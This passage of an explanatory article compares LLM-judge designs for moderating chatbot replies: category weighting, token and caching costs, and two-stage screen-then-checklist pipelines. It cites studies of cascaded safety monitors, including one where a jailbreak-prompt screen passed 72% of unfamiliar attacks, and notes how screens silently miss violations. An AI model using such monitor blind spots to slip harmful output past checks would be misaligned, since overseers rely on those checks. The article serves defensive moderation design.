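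A developer who is unsure of the exact weights can set a range and accept a ranking only if it holds for every set of weights in that range. For A and B, a range of 0.1 to 0.4 per category gives no ranking, since A is worse when medical advice has a weight of 0.4 and B is worse when it has 0.1. Pan and colleagues applied a range of 0.2 to 0.4 to human ratings of chatbots on four criteria. This settled 756 comparisons that couldn't be decided without trade-offs, usually because three criteria favored one side and the fourth favored the other. These results disagreed with the raters' overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when no trade-off was needed. In a more cautious version, safety could weigh up to 0.55, which left 238 of the 756 undecided again because safety was the only criterion favoring the other side.

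These findings apply only partly to violation labels. Pan and colleagues studied judgments about which of two answers is better, while a moderation judge usually decides whether one reply is acceptable. If the policy treats any violation as unsafe, a yes for privacy and a no for harassment don't conflict. Trade-offs arise when a developer ranks unsafe replies, for example to choose the least harmful of several drafts or to reward a model for partial improvement. The main experiment also used trivial problems and criteria such as word limits, so its percentages don't predict how often a judge would put four rude remarks above one dangerous dose. The clinic can avoid relying on the judge to weigh violations against each other by asking it only for category scores and combining them in code.

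## What each design costs, and how two stages can be combined

Separate checks make the judge read the whole reply again for every category, so they cost more than a batched checklist. The difference depends on the length of the reply, the order of the prompt and how much the judge writes.

### Tokens in and tokens out

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a reply has 800 tokens, the instructions have 200, and the policy has fifteen categories with definitions of 150 tokens each. A batched checklist reads

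200 + (15 × 150) + 800 = 3,250 tokens.

Separate checks read

15 × (200 + 150 + 800) = 17,250 tokens,

or 5.3 times as many. For a 100-token reply the ratio is only 2.6, but for a 20,000-token transcript it is 13.6. A single verdict also reads 3,250 tokens, because the judge needs the same definitions.

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on every Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. A one-word verdict costs about as much as 5 input tokens. Fifteen bare answers of 5 tokens each cost as much as 375 input tokens, which makes a batched checklist 11% more expensive than a single verdict. If the judge writes 40 tokens per category to explain its answers, the output costs as much as 3,000 input tokens, and the checklist costs almost twice as much as the single verdict.

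### Caching

With prompt caching, a provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. Separate checks can use this if the instructions and the reply come first and the category definition comes last. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the fifteen calls cost as much as

1,000 + (14 × 100) + (15 × 150) = 4,650 tokens,

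which is only 1.4 times the batched checklist.

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the shared text, and so does OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and later models. That raises the total to 4,900. Both charge a tenth of the normal input price for repeats on most models and less on some. Google Cloud's *Context cache overview* lists a 90% discount on repeats and the standard input price for creating a cache.

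The shared text also has to be long enough to qualify for the discount. OpenAI's minimum for GPT-5.6 and later is 1,024 tokens, so the 1,000 tokens in this example are 24 too few. OpenAI suggests lengthening such a prompt with useful instructions or examples. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens for most of its newest models but 4,096 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google lists 4,096 for Gemini 3.5 Flash through 3.8 Flash. The toothache reply might have 100 tokens, and with 200 tokens of instructions it would still be too short for a discount from any of the three companies.

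A batched checklist can use caching too. The policy is the same for every reply, so the developer can put the instructions and all fifteen definitions first. In steady traffic, those 2,450 tokens then cost as much as 245 uncached tokens, and the whole prompt costs as much as 1,045. This brings separate checks back to 4.7 times the cost of the checklist. The ratio of 1.4 applies only when replies arrive too rarely for the policy to stay in the cache, which lasts five minutes by default at Anthropic and at least 30 minutes at OpenAI.

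This table gives the cost per reply in input-token equivalents, with repeats at a tenth, storage of the reply at 1.25 times the normal price, and output at five times:

| Design | Prompt, no caching | Prompt, cached | Cached prompt plus answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict, one word | 3,250 | 1,045 | 1,050 |
| Batched checklist, bare answers | 3,250 | 1,045 | 1,420 |
| Batched checklist, 40 tokens per category | 3,250 | 1,045 | 4,045 |
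| Separate checks, 40 tokens per category | 17,250 | 4,900 | 7,900 |

When judges give explanations, separate checks cost about twice as much as a batched checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch measured a similar ratio, 1.8, for two of their judges.

### Waiting time

A judge writes its answer one token at a time, so fifteen explanations in one call take much longer than one explanation. Separate calls can run at the same time, so the developer waits only for the slowest one. *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025) compared one call about six qualities of an answer with six parallel calls. The parallel calls cut the typical wait by 38%, but the median input rose from 807 tokens to 2,751 and the median output from 518 to 1,270. If output is priced at five times input, the parallel calls cost 2.7 times as much. The experiment didn't measure whether the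 judgments were better.

Running calls in parallel can also cancel the caching discount. At Anthropic, stored text becomes available only when the first response starts, so fifteen simultaneous calls would all miss it. If Anthropic charged the storage price for each call, the prompts would cost as much as 21,000 tokens, which is more than without caching. To avoid this, the developer can send one call, wait for its answer to begin, and then send the other fourteen. OpenAI also lets developers fill the cache with a request that generates no answer.

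Caching saves little time on prompts this short. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* found that it cut the time to the first token of the answer by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens, compared with 67% for prompts above 150,000.

### A single verdict first, then a checklist

A developer can save more by not running the checklist on every reply. One two-stage design works like this:

1. A cheap judge, the screen, gives every reply a single verdict.
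2. Replies that the screen calls safe get no further checks.
3. Replies that it calls unsafe go to a checklist, which names the categories.

If the screen costs c₁ per reply, the checklist costs c₂ per reply, and the screen forwards a share f of replies to the checklist, the average cost per reply is c₁ + f·c₂.

The illustrative single verdict from the false-alarm example, with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%, could serve as a screen that forwards the replies it flags to a checklist. When 1% of replies violate the policy, it forwards 2.8% of all replies. At Anthropic's listed prices, and without caching, running a batched checklist with explanations on Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $25,000 per million replies. Screening the same million with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $330, and running the checklist on the forwarded replies costs about $710, for a total of about $1,040. If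 half of the replies violated the policy, the screen would forward 43.5% of them all, and the total would be about $11,200. The error rates are invented, so these figures don't show how well Haiku 5.5 would screen replies.

Most of that saving comes from the cheaper model. If Opus 5.5 also did the screening, the total would be about $13,700, because the model has to read the whole policy even to give a single verdict. That version would cost more than the checklist alone if the screen forwarded over 48% of replies. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a system can pass such a break-even point unnoticed after launch as its first stage settles fewer cases.

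The main weakness is that the checklist can't catch violations in a reply that the screen passed. If the screen and the checklist each catch 90% of violations and their errors are independent, together they catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If they tend to miss the same violations, the combined recall is higher, but it can't exceed the screen's 90%.

This design handles secondary violations better than one might expect. In the toothache reply, the dangerous dose would probably trigger the screen, and the checklist could then find the diagnosis and the insult. The design is most likely to miss subtle violations that occur alone.

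That can distort counts. In the earlier example of 300 privacy breaches, 180 were in outputs that also contained a worse violation. If the screen forwards 98% of those 180 and 70% of the other 120, and the checklist finds 90% of the breaches forwarded to it, the developer counts 234. If retraining then removed all the worse violations, the count would fall to 189, even though the model would breach privacy just as often.

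A developer can look for these misses by running the checklist on a random sample of the replies the screen passed, but the sample has to be large. In 10,000 replies with 100 violations, the illustrative screen misses 15. A 5% sample of the passed replies would contain less than one of those 15 on average.

### A checklist first, then an overall review

The stages can also run in the opposite order, with the checklist applied to every reply and an overall review only to replies with at least one yes. The illustrative checklist flags 14.8% of replies, and reviewing them with the same model would add about 8% to the cost of running the checklist alone.

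Like any second check of flagged replies, the review reduces false alarms but loses some recall. The reviewer should confirm or reject each yes from the checklist rather than give one overall verdict. A single mistaken "safe" would erase every category the checklist had found, and an "unsafe" would leave false flags next to real ones.

### Savings and losses in practice

TikTok screens videos before sending some to a more expensive model. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and discards 97.5% of traffic. A multimodal language model then judges the rest. The system costs 1.5% as much as running that model on every video, which is oddly less than the 2.5% of videos that reach it. In live tests on twelve kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41%.

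The paper doesn't report how many violating videos the router discards. The researchers drew their 50,000 test videos from the router's output, so the test can't measure those losses, and they acknowledge that violations may be missed.

Anthropic has also moved to a two-stage system. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, summarises the company's published figures. An earlier system, which scored each reply as the model wrote it, increased compute by 23.7%. In the newer one, a very simple classifier checks Claude's internal activations and forwards suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites similar work in which combining a simple classifier with a stronger one kept most of the stronger one's performance and used little more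 compute than the simple one alone.

Other studies measured what the first stage misses, which can be a great deal on unfamiliar material. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, screened prompts for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, using fixed text patterns, then a simple classifier, then a small neural network. The pipeline cost up to five times less than running the network on every prompt, and the simple classifier settled 80% of familiar prompts. But it passed 72% of attacks from sources missing from its training data with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the network.

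Two studies from related fields show how much results depend on the choice of screen. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), which covers attacks on websites, a judge with no screen caught 99% of one unfamiliar kind of attack. Adding a screen that forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic cut this to 79% or 19%, depending on the screening model. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a screen for pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages. Forwarding 89% of pages kept 95% of the true cases, but forwarding 47% kept only 69%.

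A system can catch some of the violations its first-stage screen misses by sending certain replies to the second stage even when the screen passes them. *KidsNanny* (2026) moderates images and runs its more compute-intensive second stage whenever an image contains text, even if the first stage classifies the image as safe. The clinic could similarly send every reply that contains a person's name to the privacy check.

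### Forwarding the uncertain cases

Some systems send a larger judge the cases that a smaller one is likely to get wrong, whether the smaller one called them safe or unsafe. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. On one test set, the small model had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while sending only 5% of cases to the large model. It would have beaten the large model alone because the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

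The real router fell well short of that. Its F1 at identifying the cases worth forwarding averaged about 0.50 across six test sets, which was still better than the 0.35 average from forwarding cases where the small model was uncertain. The small model's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large model would do better.

Savings also shrink as the task gets harder. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had the decision model Jev compare pairs of answers and pass uncertain pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, Jev forwarded 31%, and the combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the fee. On harder questions about correctness, the combination matched GPT-6, but Jev had to forward 74% of pairs, which saved only a quarter of the fee. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar spread in savings, with a two-stage system matching the best language-model judge on seven of their nine panels for 6%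 to 47% of its cost.

### Which design for which job

For blocking, a single verdict is usually the right starting point, because the user is waiting and one violation is enough to stop the reply. If traffic is heavy, a lightweight screen can run first. If the clinic wants to show a crisis line after a self-harm reply, it can run the checklist on blocked replies only.

To measure violation rates, a developer should run a batched checklist on a random sample of replies. Checking 10,000 of a million replies costs 1% as much as checking them all, and the sampling error on a 1% violation rate is about 0.2 percentage points either way. A screen could save as much, but it would bias the counts. Sampling works badly for very rare categories, since a violation that occurs once in 10,000 replies might not appear in the sample. For those categories, the developer may need a screen to find any examples.

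In training, a batched checklist should score every response. Screening responses first is risky because any violation the screen misses would not affect the reward. Asking for answers without explanations keeps the cost close to that of a single verdict, and the policy text stays in the cache because the calls come in quick succession.

Auditors have fewer outputs to check, but the transcripts are long and a miss is serious. *WebOverlay* recommends running the stronger model on everything in audit-grade work, and the same reasoning applies here. Caching helps most with long texts. For the 20,000-token transcript, it reduces the input cost of separate checks from 13.6 times that of an uncached batched checklist to about 2.5 times. An auditor could justify that cost if the four-cell test showed separate checks find more.

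A single verdict is enough by itself under these conditions:

- The developer would respond in the same way whichever rule the reply broke.
- Nobody will use the verdicts to count violations by category, repair replies or reward partial improvement.
- The judge reliably catches each kind of violation when it is the only one in the reply.

The last condition needs a separate test, because a judge can score well on a test set where most of the insults and leaked diagnoses appear alongside a more serious violation.
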